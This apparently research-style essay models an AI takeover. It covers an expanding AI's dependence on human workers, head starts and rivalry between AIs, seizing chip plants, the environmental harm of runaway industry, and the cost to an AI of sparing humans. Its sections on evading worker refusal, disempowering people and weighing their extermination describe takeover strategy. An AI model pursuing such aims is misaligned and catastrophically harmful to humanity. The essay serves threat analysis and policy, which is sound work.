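Workers' ability to refuse is probably their best protection, but it works only if they act together. If 10,000 engineers can keep a chip plant running and the AI needs only 6,000 of them, a strike by a third won't shut the plant down. Workers are also unlikely to strike if they don't know they are working for an AI with aims of its own, or if they believe a rival country would gain from a shutdown.

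### Why a small early lead matters

Factories and power plants can be used to build more of both, so at the start they are worth far more to an expanding AI than their size suggests, especially if it has a rival. If industry doubles every year, an AI that started with 10% more of it and had no rival would reach any later size just 50 days sooner (log₂ 1.1 ≈ 0.14 years). But if it had an otherwise equal rival, the extra 10% would give it 52.4% of their combined industry instead of half. If both kept growing at the same rate, it would still hold that share when they had used up all the good sites.

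A longer lead has a larger effect. Suppose AI A starts with one automated factory, and AI B starts with an identical one a year later. Both double their factories every year. When B has one, A has two. Eight years later, B has 256 and A has 512. A still has two thirds of the total, but its lead has grown from one factory to 256. In general,

A's share = 1 / (1 + 2^(−head start / doubling time))

| A's head start | Share if industry doubles every year | Every month | Every week |
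|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 50.1% | 51% | 55% |
| 1 month | 51% | 67% | 95% |
| 1 year | 67% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 2 years | 80% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Christiano argues that going a couple of days faster could give one AI a much larger share of all resources, while hardly changing the total that all the AIs could obtain. But if growth is peaceful and each doubling takes a year, a two-day lead gives almost no advantage. His argument holds only if doublings are much faster, or if a slightly stronger side can seize what the other has.

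A difference in growth rates soon matters more than a head start. Suppose A gives people none of its output and doubles every 12 months, while B gives them half and doubles every 20 months, in line with Binder's estimates. If they start with equal industries, A is four times as large as B after five years and 16 times as large after ten. By then B has grown to 64 times its original size, but it may no longer be able to defend itself.

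The gap would widen further if growth accelerated. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) uses a simple equation in which an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is its starting size and k sets the speed of growth. Suppose two separate economies follow this equation and start at sizes 1.1 and 1. When the larger reaches 100, the smaller is only at about 10, so the initial 10% lead has grown to about tenfold.

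Trade and copying make it harder for one country or group of countries to outgrow everyone else. If two economies trade freely, each benefits from the other's growth, so Forethought thinks the leader would need more than half of world output before it could pull ahead of the rest combined. Breaking off trade would also be costly, since no country makes everything needed for advanced chips. Rivals could copy the leader's inventions or take its machines apart to see how they work. Forethought considers copying the strongest objection and doubts that a leader could prevent it without a large, coordinated effort.

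A single company, or an AI that controlled one, would start much further behind. Forethought supposes that such a company acquires $1 trillion of factories and equipment, against about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. If the others did not grow, it would overtake them all after nine doublings, which would take nine months at one doubling a month or nine years at one a year. At the slower rate, others would have plenty of time to build automated factories of their own. An AI alone would find it hard to grow fast enough, so most early conflicts would probably involve AIs that worked with governments or large companies.

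A lead too small to outgrow the world may still be large enough to matter in a war. Binder notes that a two-year head start with a one-year doubling time gives four times the production, and an automated economy would need few people to make or operate its weapons. In a podcast, Forethought researchers suggest that an economy twice the size of a rival's could have a technological advantage of 30 years, which is roughly how long countries have recently taken to double their output. This holds only if the larger economy also turns its extra output into new technology, because twice as many factories of the same kind would make twice as many weapons but not necessarily better ones.

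### Rival AIs, and the people who could build them

Christiano thinks that conflict between AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover. To win a war, an AI might need to develop quickly or take resources from people, even if it would have left them alone in peacetime. The example of the 12-month and 20-month doubling times shows why. Greenblatt similarly argues that in an industrial race between AIs that can't coordinate, an AI that cared slightly about people might let them die because supporting them would take a substantial share of its resources.

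Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. That would be plausible if an AI invented molecular factories that doubled every hour, but much less so if factories took a year to double and rivals could see them from orbit. In the same discussion, Kokotajlo called it plausible that several groups would compete, though he put the probability at no more than 80%.

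Rival AIs might also settle their differences peacefully. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) suggests that advanced AIs might be able to make credible commitments that people can't. If so, they could avoid the broken promises that lead to war in Goldstein's model.

But if AIs make peace, they could divide the gains among themselves and leave humanity out of the negotiations, as a commenter on Soares's post remarks. Kokotajlo expects competing AIs to coordinate well enough to disempower people, as colonial powers often did while fighting one another. His analogy is a useful warning, but some peoples kept their independence for a time by playing one colonial power off against another. People who still controlled chip plants or power stations might likewise be valuable allies to a weaker AI.

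Soares gives a different reason for an AI to act against people, which applies even if it has no rival yet. People who have built one superintelligence could build another. He thinks killing them would be easier for the AI than watching everyone well enough to prevent this or protecting all its infrastructure from whatever they built next.

The researcher Carl Shulman argues in reply that a civilisation of AIs could run several superintelligent police for every person. This would take little energy compared with keeping the person alive, and a tiny fraction of the AIs' total resources. His argument is a good answer for the period after AIs have secure control. But an AI in the dependent stage would have far too few computers and robots to guard eight billion people, so its fear of a rival would be strongest when surveillance was hardest.

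At that stage, however, many of the people the AI needed most would also be among those best able to build a rival. Chip engineers and data-centre staff could maintain its hardware or help to make a competitor's, so killing them would remove a workforce as well as a threat. The AI would gain more by controlling the supply of advanced chips, because a rival superintelligence would be hard to build without them. Soares's argument is therefore a better reason to expect an early struggle over a small number of chip plants than an early massacre. The incentive to kill would grow once robots could do the engineers' work.

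### When trade would be better than war

An AI can often get what it needs more easily by buying it than by fighting for it. The seller of a power station also hands over the manuals and usually the staff, whereas a war might destroy the station. Greenblatt notes that sparing people could help an AI keep human allies through a transitional period. Killing people openly would also unite governments that might otherwise compete for the AI's help.

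The law now gives AIs little to gain from honest trade. An AI that can't own anything can't keep the benefits of a bargain, and it has nothing to lose by breaking the law. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that people and moderately powerful AIs would probably be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace.

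Salib and Goldstein therefore propose that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. Humans and AIs could then make many small deals. Cheating on any one deal would gain little and put later deals at risk. Fines would also deter an AI that owned property. Salib and Goldstein think political rights are probably unnecessary for this purpose, although Goldstein suggests elsewhere that letting AIs take part in democratic institutions could reduce the risk of war.

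Trade could continue even after robots became better than people at every job. Suppose an hour of a robot's time is worth $100 if it assembles gearboxes and $40 if it moves boxes. A person moves boxes half as fast, so an hour of their work is worth $20. While robots are scarce, the AI gains by hiring the person for $15 and keeping the robot on gearboxes. For this reason, Salib and Goldstein expect AIs to outsource less valuable work to people.

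The reasoning gets weaker as the number of robots grows. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock for five years would cost about 70 cents an hour, plus electricity and repairs. Once the AI could build as many robots as it liked, it would pay a person who worked half as fast only about half that. People could still trade with the AI, but few could live on what they earned.

Property rights could also help an AI become more powerful than the people who enforce them. Salib and Goldstein consider the worry that AIs would use contracts to gain power, and argue that where the rights made any difference, the expected effect would be beneficial. This is persuasive for an AI with modest aims that stays about as powerful as people, but less so for one that wants to expand. Every profitable deal would help that AI buy more factories, and the threat of a fine would do little to deter it once no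 court could collect the money. Goldstein's proposal to cap increases in AI capabilities would address that problem more directly, though a cap would also have to cover the number of machines the AI controlled.

### What governments could do with the time

A long dependent stage would give people time to notice the danger and respond. Factories reported making or shipping about 41,000 humanoid robots from the start of 2025 to mid-2026. Ten million capable ones working around the clock could match the hours of 30 million people, which fits Cotra's guess of tens of millions of workers. Reaching ten million would take eight doublings, or four years if humanoid production kept doubling every six months and the total grew equally fast. The most recent doubling in the world's number of robots took six years, according to Forethought, and at that pace eight doublings would take 48 years.

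Robot numbers are worth tracking because governments can count shipments, but they only roughly measure how much AI still depends on people. Most of today's humanoids can't do skilled repairs, and an AI could replace many workers with specialised machines that don't look like people. A better measure would be the number of people the AI supply chain still needs, which Cotra wants someone to track.

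People could easily miss AIs approaching self-sufficiency. Planned Obsolescence points out that nobody would hand an important job to AIs that were only just adequate, so people might not learn when AIs first became able to do it alone. Governments could ask power companies and chipmakers to record how often staff had to step in, and test how long a plant could run safely without them. These records would give earlier warning than waiting for companies to dismiss their last workers.

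Governments would also need to know who commands the machines. Coefficient Giving observes that the most dangerous physical actions today require several people to cooperate, and robots could remove that check. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Forethought's *How should we navigate explosive AI progress?* summarises, that military and government leaders could replace all their human staff with AI systems. A factory controlled by one general might therefore be as dangerous as one controlled by an AI. Requiring several independent people to approve a change in a factory's use, such as from making cars to making weapons, would make it harder for either a person or an AI to seize control.

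Coefficient Giving's list of open questions includes whether people could deliberately keep AI reliant on them, and whether any robot parts come from a single producer that would be hard to replace. Control over such parts could slow the growth of a robot workforce, but only while nobody could make substitutes. Reliance on people would be a poor safeguard if workers followed an AI's instructions through earpieces without knowing what they were building. To be able to refuse, they would need to understand the work and have somewhere to report their concerns.

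Slowing industrial growth would leave more time for such measures to work. Forethought expects a slower industrial explosion to delay when AI could overthrow humanity, other things being equal, because many routes to takeover involve AI controlling new physical infrastructure. But a country that slowed down alone could fall behind militarily, and Binder thinks the profits would tempt someone to allow what others had banned. An agreement between the largest producers of chips and robots would be more effective than a ban in one country. It would be easiest to enforce early, while there were few plants and they still needed human staff.

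## What would such growth do to the places where people live?

An AI could make most of Earth unlivable just by building on it, without ever fighting anyone. If it kept today's methods, air pollution and carbon dioxide would do serious harm within about four doublings of world energy use, though cleaner methods would avoid most of that harm. Solar panels would start to displace farms and forests after about six doublings. Waste heat would become dangerous after seven to nine, and the only sure remedy is to use less energy on Earth. If energy use doubled every year, all of this could happen within a decade.

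| Harm | Doublings until it is severe worldwide | What would prevent or delay it |
|---|---|---|
| Dirty air, with today's filters | 1 to 3 | Better filters, sites far from cities |
| Carbon dioxide from fossil fuels | 3 to 4 | Solar or nuclear power |
| Shortage of fresh water | 4 to 6 | Seawater, desalination |
| Loss of pasture, forest and farmland to panels | 6 to 8 | Building in deserts or in space |
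| Waste heat | 7 to 9 | Using less energy on Earth |

### Smoke and carbon dioxide

Outdoor air pollution already kills several million people a year. The average person breathes about 30 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre of air. We assume here that half of that comes from industry and power plants. If both grew eightfold (three doublings) with today's filters, the average would rise to about 135 micrograms, which is worse than Delhi's present annual average.

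Filters take few resources to build compared with the factories they serve. If they added 5% to the equipment an industry needed, growth would be about 5% slower, and eight one-year doublings would take about five months longer. An AI would have some reason of its own to install them, since soot reduces the output of solar panels.

Carbon dioxide does its damage later and for much longer. Fossil fuels have released about 1,800 billion tonnes of it so far. Binder estimates that making the buildings and machines that now exist took about a third of all the coal and oil people have burned, and a quarter of the gas. Building a second set the same way would therefore release roughly 550 billion tonnes. Each 1,000 billion tonnes warms the planet by about 0.45°C, so after n doublings of the stock

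added warming ≈ 0.25°C × (2ⁿ − 1)

Three doublings would add 1.7°C and four would add 3.7°C, on top of the roughly 1.4°C of warming since the 1800s. Fuel for running the new machines would add more.

The fuel would not run out in time to prevent this. Oil would become scarce after about two doublings, but coal holds about 90% of the energy in the remaining fossil fuels, based on the resource figures in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026). People might also get little warning, because the heating from a tonne of carbon dioxide takes about ten years to peak. An industry that doubled every year could complete all four doublings before people felt most of the heat.

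Switching to solar power with four-hour batteries would lengthen Binder's doubling time from 11 months to 18, so three doublings would take 21 months longer. The shortage of oil would push an AI towards a switch like this anyway. A larger industry could also clean up its own pollution. Removing 550 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, at about 7 billion joules per tonne, would use more than six years of today's world energy supply, but only about ten weeks of the supply after five doublings.

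### Panels on fields and forests

At 40 watts per square metre, Binder's plastic solar film would supply about 6,000 terawatts if it covered all of the world's 149 million square kilometres of land. Starting from the 18 terawatts that Binder uses for present demand, that is

log₂(6,000 / 18) ≈ 8.4 doublings

Most of the land stays free until the last two or three.

| Doublings | Power (terawatts) | Land under panels |
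|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 0.3% |
| 4 | 290 | 5% |
| 5 | 580 | 10% |
| 6 | 1,150 | 19% |
| 7 | 2,300 | 39% |
| 8 | 4,600 | 77% |
| 8.4 | 6,000 | 100% |

Deserts and other barren ground make up about 19% of the land, so an AI could complete six doublings without clearing a farm or a forest. The seventh would take nearly as much land as all the world's pasture, and the eighth about as much as all its forests and cropland combined. If the AI doubled once a year, people might see panels only in deserts and, two years later, have almost nowhere left to grow food.

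Clearing the vegetation would also warm the climate. If all the carbon in living things burned or rotted, it would release about 2,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and add roughly 0.9°C.

Cropland covers about 11% of Earth's land. An AI that left it free would give up log₂(1 / 0.89) ≈ 0.17 doublings, or about two months of growth at one doubling a year. But the fields would still need rain and tolerable temperatures, and an industry covering everything around them would change both.

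Davidson and colleagues' higher limit is about 3,000 times today's energy capture. Applied to the present energy supply, that is 5.7 × 10¹⁶ watts, about twice all the sunlight that reaches the land surface. Panels would have to cover the sea as well and turn about 60% of the light into power. They would shade the plankton that nearly all ocean life depends on for food.

### Water, rock and lead

People take about 4,000 cubic kilometres of fresh water a year from rivers, lakes and wells. Cooling is the use most closely tied to energy. If industry evaporated water to remove the heat from all 19 terawatts of today's energy use, it would use up about 250 cubic kilometres a year. After four doublings of energy use, cooling would need as much water as people now take for every purpose. After six, it would need about 16,000 cubic kilometres a year, more than the rivers and aquifers within easy reach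 can supply.

An AI could avoid a general shortage of fresh water by desalinating seawater, which takes relatively little energy. Desalinating a cubic metre takes about 11 million joules, less than half a per cent of the heat that the water carries away when it evaporates. Industry on the coast could use seawater directly, and solar farms need little cooling water. Replacing all the fresh water people now take would require about 1.4 terawatts, plus the power to pump it inland. Those 1.4 terawatts are 7% of today's energy supply, but would be about 0.2% of the supply after five doublings. A shortage is more likely to be early and local, where a chip plant or data centre shares a river with farms and nobody has built a desalination plant.

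Mining waste is harder to avoid. Companies dig up roughly 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of copper, so the 5.3 billion tonnes of copper in Binder's solar power system for all land would leave about a trillion tonnes of waste rock. That is around as much as a century of the world's mine tailings at today's rate. Poorer ores would produce even more. Tailings can leak acid and metals into rivers for decades, and most of the damage occurs downstream, so the choice of mine sites matters a great deal to people living downstream.

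The panels could spread pollution more widely. Covering all land with Binder's film would take about 10 billion tonnes of plastic, more than 20 years of world production, and the film is meant to last one year. The system would also contain about 360 million tonnes of lead. If it all leaked into the top ten centimetres of the world's soil, it would add about 18 milligrams per kilogram. After 11 generations of film had leaked this way, soil everywhere would reach 200 milligrams per kilogram, the level at which American regulators start to worry about lead in gardens. Recycling the old film would prevent most of this, and an AI short of tin and caesium would have another reason to do it.

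### Why reactors add more heat than panels

Only some of an industry's waste heat adds to the heat Earth would have received anyway. A reactor adds heat at the surface, because the energy in uranium, or in the hydrogen used for fusion, would otherwise have stayed in atomic nuclei. Sunlight that falls on dark ground, however, would have warmed the ground anyway. A solar panel there sends part of that energy to a factory, which releases it as heat somewhere else.

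Panels do add heat if they are darker than what they cover, because they absorb light that the ground used to reflect. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, give the amount as

extra heat = power captured × (A − Aₚ) / (1 − Aₚ)

Here A is the share of sunlight that the planet reflected before the panels were installed, and Aₚ is the share that the panels reflect. If A is 0.3 and the panels are perfectly black, the extra heat is 30% of the power. Balbi and Lingam call this a lower bound, partly because it assumes that panels convert all the light they absorb.

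Real panels convert perhaps a fifth of sunlight into electricity, so the ground beneath them matters much more. For example, at a site that averages 200 watts of sunlight per square metre, a panel might yield 40 watts per square metre and reflect 10% of the light.

| Source of 40 watts of electricity | Heat added to the planet (watts) |
|---|---|
| Panel over forest that reflected 15% | 10 |
| Panel over sand that reflected 35% | 50 |
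| Reactor with an efficiency of one third | 120 |

A panel over bright sand therefore adds more heat than it produces in electricity. Deserts are the best place for panels to save farmland, but among the worst for keeping the planet cool. Covering all barren ground would add as much as 1.4 × 10¹⁵ watts of heat if all of it were as bright as that sand. Averaged over the planet, that is 2.7 watts per square metre, the same as Balbi and Lingam's figure for the extra heat that greenhouse gases from human activity now trap. An AI could reduce this heating by making panels that reflect the infrared light their cells can't use, or by whitening other ground.

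Solar power beamed down from satellites would not have this advantage, because the light would otherwise have missed Earth and all of its energy would be new heat.

### How hot, and after how many doublings

Waste heat today averages 0.04 watts per square metre, about a seventieth of the heating from greenhouse gas emissions, so it hardly affects the world's temperature. After six doublings, waste heat would roughly equal today's greenhouse heating.

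Balbi and Lingam calculate the warming by balancing the heat that reaches the surface against the heat that Earth radiates, which rises with the fourth power of temperature:

warming = 288 × [(1 + waste heat / absorbed sunlight)^(1/4) − 1]

The 288 is Earth's average surface temperature in kelvin. The next table applies the formula to an industry that runs on nuclear or fusion power and grows from 1.9 × 10¹³ watts.

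| Doublings | Waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Warming |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1% | 0.7°C |
| 8 | 4% | 3°C |
| 9 | 8% | 6°C |
| 10 | 16% | 11°C |
| 11 | 32% | 21°C |
| 12 | 65% | 38°C |
| 12.6 | 100% | 55°C |

Balbi and Lingam cite research suggesting that a rapid rise of about 6°C could cause a global collapse of biodiversity, and that 12°C could make large regions uninhabitable for people and most other mammals. At around 42°C, large amounts of water vapour would reach the upper atmosphere and Earth would slowly lose its water to space. An industry would pass these three levels after about nine, ten and twelve doublings.

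The real limits probably come sooner, because the formula holds the atmosphere constant. Warmer air contains more water vapour, which traps more heat. Standard estimates of how the climate responds to carbon dioxide include this effect and give about 0.8°C of warming per watt per square metre, compared with 0.3°C in the formula. At the higher rate, seven doublings would eventually warm the planet by nearly 4°C, and eight by nearly 8°C. Dangerous warming would arrive about five doublings before waste heat matched the absorbed sunlight.

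The oceans would delay the warming only briefly. After nine doublings, a year's waste heat could warm the top 100 metres of them by about 2°C.

More efficient machines would help only if the AI used less energy as a result, instead of building more of them. Shading the planet could offset some of the heat, but to cancel the waste heat of nine doublings, mirrors in orbit or particles in the air would have to cut the sunlight Earth absorbs by about 8%. The shade wouldn't harm an industry powered by fusion, but crops and solar panels would get less light.

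### What boiling the oceans would take

Ryan Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research list "boiling the oceans" among the ways industrial expansion might kill people. People often use the phrase loosely to mean extreme waste heat. That heat would kill everyone outdoors long before the oceans actually boiled.

Nachtrieb and Smith put the world's seawater at 1,386 million cubic kilometres, or about 1.4 × 10²¹ kilograms. Heating a kilogram from 4°C to 100°C takes 0.4 million joules, and turning it into steam takes another 2.26 million. The total is

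1.39 × 10²¹ × 2.66 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁷ joules

This figure is rough because the steam would press on the remaining water with up to 260 times today's air pressure, raising its boiling point far above 100°C.

Earth takes almost 1,000 years to absorb enough energy from the Sun to boil the oceans. Burning all the remaining fossil fuels would release less than a five-thousandth of that energy, enough to warm the oceans directly by about a tenth of a degree, though the carbon dioxide would warm them far more. Fusing the deuterium in seawater, a heavy form of hydrogen, could release more than 4,000 times the energy needed to boil the oceans, by Nachtrieb and Smith's figures.

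Getting the surface to 100°C is much easier than boiling the water away. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that energy use would have to grow about 22,000-fold, which is 14.4 doublings, or 67 years at 15% annual growth. But their model leaves out the greenhouse effect, so it starts from a planet at about −18°C. Starting from the actual average of 15°C reduces the growth needed to 13.4 doublings.

Industry could also make the oceans evaporate completely without first heating Earth to 100°C. A very moist atmosphere can radiate only about 300 watts per square metre to space, and Earth already absorbs 240 from the Sun. If waste heat stayed above the remaining 60 for long enough, the oceans would keep evaporating until they were gone. Waste heat would pass that level between industry's tenth and eleventh doublings, but the excess would be so small at first that evaporation would take thousands of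 years. Even if waste heat equalled the sunlight Earth absorbs, the oceans would take about 1,300 years to evaporate.

Boiling the oceans in a year would take 1.2 × 10²⁰ watts, which would take between 22 and 23 doublings to reach. Solar panels on Earth could not provide this much power, since it is nearly 700 times the sunlight the planet intercepts. The AI would need fusion plants or sunlight beamed from space, and conditions on the surface would be destroying its factories while it used that power. An AI with that much power would almost certainly have moved most of its industry elsewhere.

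### Stopping early on Earth

Slower growth would delay these harms but not prevent most of them, because land use and waste heat depend on how large the industry becomes. Balbi and Lingam find that even growth of 1% a year would end habitable conditions within about 1,000 years. Slower growth could make carbon dioxide worse, because the industry would burn more fuel to run its machines during each doubling. The extra time would mainly help with installing cleaner equipment and moving people away from mines and smelters.

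Balbi and Lingam see two ways for a technological species to avoid overheating its planet. It can stop increasing its energy use or move energy-intensive work into space or onto lifeless worlds. An expanding AI would prefer to move the work. If it stopped building on Earth after six doublings, its panels could fit on barren ground, and good panel design could keep the added warming to a fraction of a degree or so.

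The delay would depend on how quickly industry could grow in space. If the AI stopped after six doublings on Earth, it would give up another 2.4 doublings there and have to make them in space. If industry doubled every two years in space and every year on Earth, those 2.4 doublings would take about 2.4 years longer. If it doubled equally fast in both places, moving to space would add little beyond the time and cost of launching the equipment. The AI would also need a seed that could make nearly all its own parts. Suppose machines stop needing people in year 10 and such a seed is ready in year 17. If Earth's industry doubled every year from year 10, it would complete its sixth doubling in year 16, and the AI would have to wait about a year for the seed. At the slower pace that Binder's figures imply, the sixth doubling would come around year 23, well after the seed was ready.

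An AI that cared only about its machines could keep building on Earth after much of the planet had become too hot for people, perhaps for two more doublings. Many chips and motors work at 60°C, and the AI could cool the rest.

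## What would it cost an AI to keep people alive?

An AI with secure control could probably keep everyone alive by delaying its expansion by a few weeks to a few years. It would lose around a billionth, or less, of the resources it could ever reach. An AI that cared slightly about people might well accept that loss, but an indifferent AI would refuse because it would get nothing in return.

### A planet, a shelter or a stored mind

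How much an AI would give up to keep people alive depends on what it preserves. It would give up the most by keeping Earth habitable, with its farms, climate and wildlife, because it would have to stop building here early and do the rest in space. It would give up less by moving people into shelters with their own air, food and cooling while the planet outside became unlivable. It would probably give up the least by scanning people's brains and keeping their minds as data, which a computer could later run as simulations, though nobody has yet done this with a human brain.

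Christiano guesses that keeping Earth livable enough for people to survive would slow an AI down by "more like a month than a year". In 2025 notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt estimates that keeping people physically alive would probably delay the AI by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. In the discussion below the notes, Greenblatt estimates that sparing Earth itself would delay it by less than three years, and probably by less than one. The AI could build at full speed until it had enough industry to make shelters, pause if necessary while people moved in, and then finish the expansion.

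Neither of them gives a calculation, but a rough one produces similar results. Suppose each person in a shelter needs 10 kilowatts, mostly to grow food under lamps, and 100 tonnes of building, about the mass of a small brick house. Eight billion people would need 80 terawatts, roughly four times the world's present energy supply. Their needs would stay the same while the AI's industry grew, so supplying the power would set the industry back by a fixed amount:

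delay = doubling time × log₂(1 / (1 − f))

Here f is the share of the AI's power that people use when they move in. Building the shelters adds a second delay. People now extract about 100 billion tonnes of materials a year, so 800 billion tonnes of shelters would take today's industry eight years, and an industry 64 times larger six or seven weeks. The next table adds the two delays for an industry that doubles every year.

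| Size of industry when people move in | Share of power for people | Total delay |
|---|---|---|
| 16 times today's | 26% | 11 months |
| 64 times | 7% | 12 weeks |
| 128 times | 3% | 6 weeks |
| 256 times | 2% | 3 weeks |

Solar panels and waste heat would make much of Earth hard to live on from about the seventh doubling, when industry is 128 times larger. The AI would probably need the shelters by then, which would delay its expansion by about six weeks. That is close to Christiano's estimate of a month, though moving everyone could add to the delay. Airlines carry about 5 billion passengers a year, so flying eight billion people to distant shelters in six weeks would take about 14 times as many flights as airlines run now. Building shelters near people's homes would avoid most of this travel.

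Sparing the planet would take longer. Stopping industrial growth on Earth after six doublings could delay the AI by about 2.4 years if industry grew half as fast in space. That is within Greenblatt's limit of three years, but only if a seed is ready when the AI needs it. A commenter on the notes suspected that starting from the Moon and then Mercury would cause delays that are much harder to avoid. If a seed needed 20 years to become independent and Earth's industry completed its six doublings in six years, the AI would have to wait 14 years. It might accept that wait if it also cared about whales and chimpanzees, since shelters would do little for them.

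Stored minds need almost no space or power, so the AI would mainly give up the time it takes to scan people before they die. If a machine could scan one brain a day, scanning everyone in a month would take about 270 million machines. Many people would regard being scanned and stored as death, and Greenblatt counts it as death too if the person wouldn't accept it after thinking it over, or if the AI never runs the copy. A commenter on the online essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes an option that would require even less of the AI, in which everyone now alive would die but the AI would keep genetic data and internet archives and use them to rebuild humanity when convenient.

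### What a year of delay loses

As the universe expands, any delay puts some galaxies out of reach. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates how much of the universe a spacecraft or signal leaving now could still reach. The answer is a sphere with a radius of 16.5 billion light years, which contains about 20 billion galaxies. Its radius shrinks by about one light year per year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the share lost each year is about

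3 × 1 / 16.5 billion ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰

Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion and puts the loss at about three galaxies a year.

| Delay | Share of the reachable universe lost | Galaxies lost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 1 in a trillion | 0.02 |
| 1 month | 1 in 60 billion | 0.25 |
| 1 year | 1 in 5 billion | 3 |
| 5 years | 1 in a billion | 15 |
| 14 years | 1 in 360 million | 42 |
| 50 million years | 1% | about 200 million |

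These figures support Greenblatt's claim that keeping people alive would take well below a billionth of long-run resources. An AI could wait almost five years before it lost a billionth, and even the 14-year wait for a seed would lose it less than three billionths. Christiano puts an AI's gain from killing people at between a trillionth and a billionth, which is what it would lose by waiting between two days and five years.

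Greenblatt's suggestion of a trillionth for stored minds is harder to believe, because it allows a delay of only two days. If the scanning took a month, the AI could devote no more than about 7% of its industry to it. Scanning within that limit would be easy for a very large industry but not for one the size of today's.

Ord's figures assume the standard model of cosmology, in which the universe's expansion keeps accelerating, but they depend little on the speed of the AI's spacecraft. At a tenth of the speed of light, the AI could reach only a thousandth as much matter as it could at nearly light speed, but it would still lose nearly the same share for each year of delay. Once the AI had spread, supporting people would take a tiny share of its resources. The reachable universe contains at least 10²¹ stars, so even giving people a whole star would use no more than a billionth of a trillionth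 of them.

Ord (2020) argues in *The precipice* that this relative loss is what matters, and that humanity therefore has no need to rush into space. A year of preparation would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of success by just one part in 5 billion. The same reasoning applies to an AI that wants as many galaxies as possible. It would accept a year's delay for a tiny improvement in its spacecraft, but it would also kill people to remove a tiny risk. If people had more than one chance in 5 billion of ruining the whole expansion, the AI would expect to lose more by leaving them free than by waiting a year.

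Christiano thinks a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce that risk to much less than one in a billion by using much less than a trillionth of its resources. This is plausible once the AI has billions of robots and people have no weapons that could damage the robots. But an AI would find it hard to be that sure of anything, including its own calculations. It might therefore prefer shelters or stored minds to a free population on a living planet, even if they saved little time.

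### Why an indifferent AI would refuse

In *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even if an AI needed very few resources to keep people alive, it would do so only if it wanted to. You could keep 41 stones in your house with almost no effort, but you don't. Most people also don't feed the nearest anthill, though they could easily spare the sugar.

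Yudkowsky compares the sunlight that reaches Earth with a billionaire's small change. Earth receives about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, and the same fraction of the $170 billion owned by Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, is about $77. Arnault can afford to send a stranger $77, but that doesn't mean he will. He also wouldn't pay the stranger $77 for a biscuit, even if he would enjoy it, because he can buy biscuits for less elsewhere.

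Commenters on the essay objected that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, more than a million times the sum in question. Someone who expected him to spare a little for others would have been right. One commenter also thought the comparison unfair because people would be asking to keep a planet they already have, which is more sympathetic than asking for a gift.

The objections show that Arnault is a poor example of indifference because he gives to causes he cares about. The main point still holds, because an indifferent AI has no such concern for people.

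However, the sunlight comparison leaves out most of the sacrifice, which comes early, while the AI's factories are still on Earth. Suppose an AI had already enclosed the Sun in collectors and was still doubling its industry every year. Leaving Earth its usual share of light would set the AI back by about a fiftieth of a second. It would also have to steer collectors around the gap, since those closer to the Sun orbit faster than Earth does, and aim their waste heat elsewhere, because, as *If Anyone Builds It* points out, the infrared would otherwise overheat the planet. This would take real engineering effort, but by then the AI would have an enormous industry to do it with.

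Yudkowsky also notes that human bodies run on about 100 watts each, or 800 gigawatts for everyone. Growing the food under lamps would take about 100 times as much power, but even that is a tiny fraction of the Sun's output. He argues from this that an AI wouldn't need a large solar system to keep people alive if it wanted to.

### Would slight concern be enough?

Christiano argues that even a faint preference for keeping people alive could save them. He points out that human societies spend far more than a trillionth of their resources (a trillionth is about $100 a year for all of humanity) on protecting the environment, helping strangers and honouring gods that many of their members doubt exist. He thinks an AI could easily end up with slight concern for the civilisation that created it, because minds form preferences in messy ways. He also warns that an AI could instead have a slight preference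 for people being dead.

Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something like humans, but he expects it to build an improved imitation and let the originals die. Similarly, people who set out to protect nature might decide to end the suffering of wild animals, and change nature greatly by doing so. An AI might also be satisfied with something that only resembled people, as a child who wants a pet may be satisfied with a soft toy.

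Even an AI that cared about actual people might not spare them. In the discussion of Greenblatt's notes, a commenter imagines a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents. The shopper likes apples, but unless they want variety, they buy only peaches rather than devote 1% of the shopping to apples. An AI might similarly like having people in the universe but prefer to have three extra galaxies instead.

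Greenblatt has a different kind of concern in mind, in which the AI is willing to spend some small share of whatever it has. Let R be all the resources the AI could reach and c the share it would lose by sparing people. If it sets aside a share s for people, it spares them when

s > c

If people are instead worth a fixed amount v to it, and the AI values every additional galaxy equally, it spares them when

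v > c × R

For a year's delay, c, the fraction of its resources the AI would lose, is one part in 5 billion. An AI that set aside a billionth of its resources for people would easily spare them, however large the universe was. An AI that placed a fixed value on people would spare them only if it valued them more than three galaxies, which contain hundreds of billions of stars. If it then discovered that the reachable universe was ten times larger, it would have to value them ten times more to spare them.

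The same resources can therefore look negligible or enormous. Another commenter assumes that a person needs about eight tonnes of matter to live comfortably, and calculates that an ideal computer of that mass could perform about 10³⁹ operations a second. All the computers that existed when the commenter wrote would need roughly 3 billion years to do what this one could do in a second. The commenter concludes that an AI would never leave so much computing power unused. Yet eight tonnes for each of eight billion people is only about a hundred-billionth of Earth's mass.

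Greenblatt accepts that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would not keep people alive. But he thinks concern for existing beings is fairly natural, and says that even people who try to maximise the total good probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. This example supports his view less than it seems to, because most people treat mass murder as forbidden almost regardless of the benefit, which is a much stronger commitment than slight concern. An AI could lack that commitment and still like having people around.

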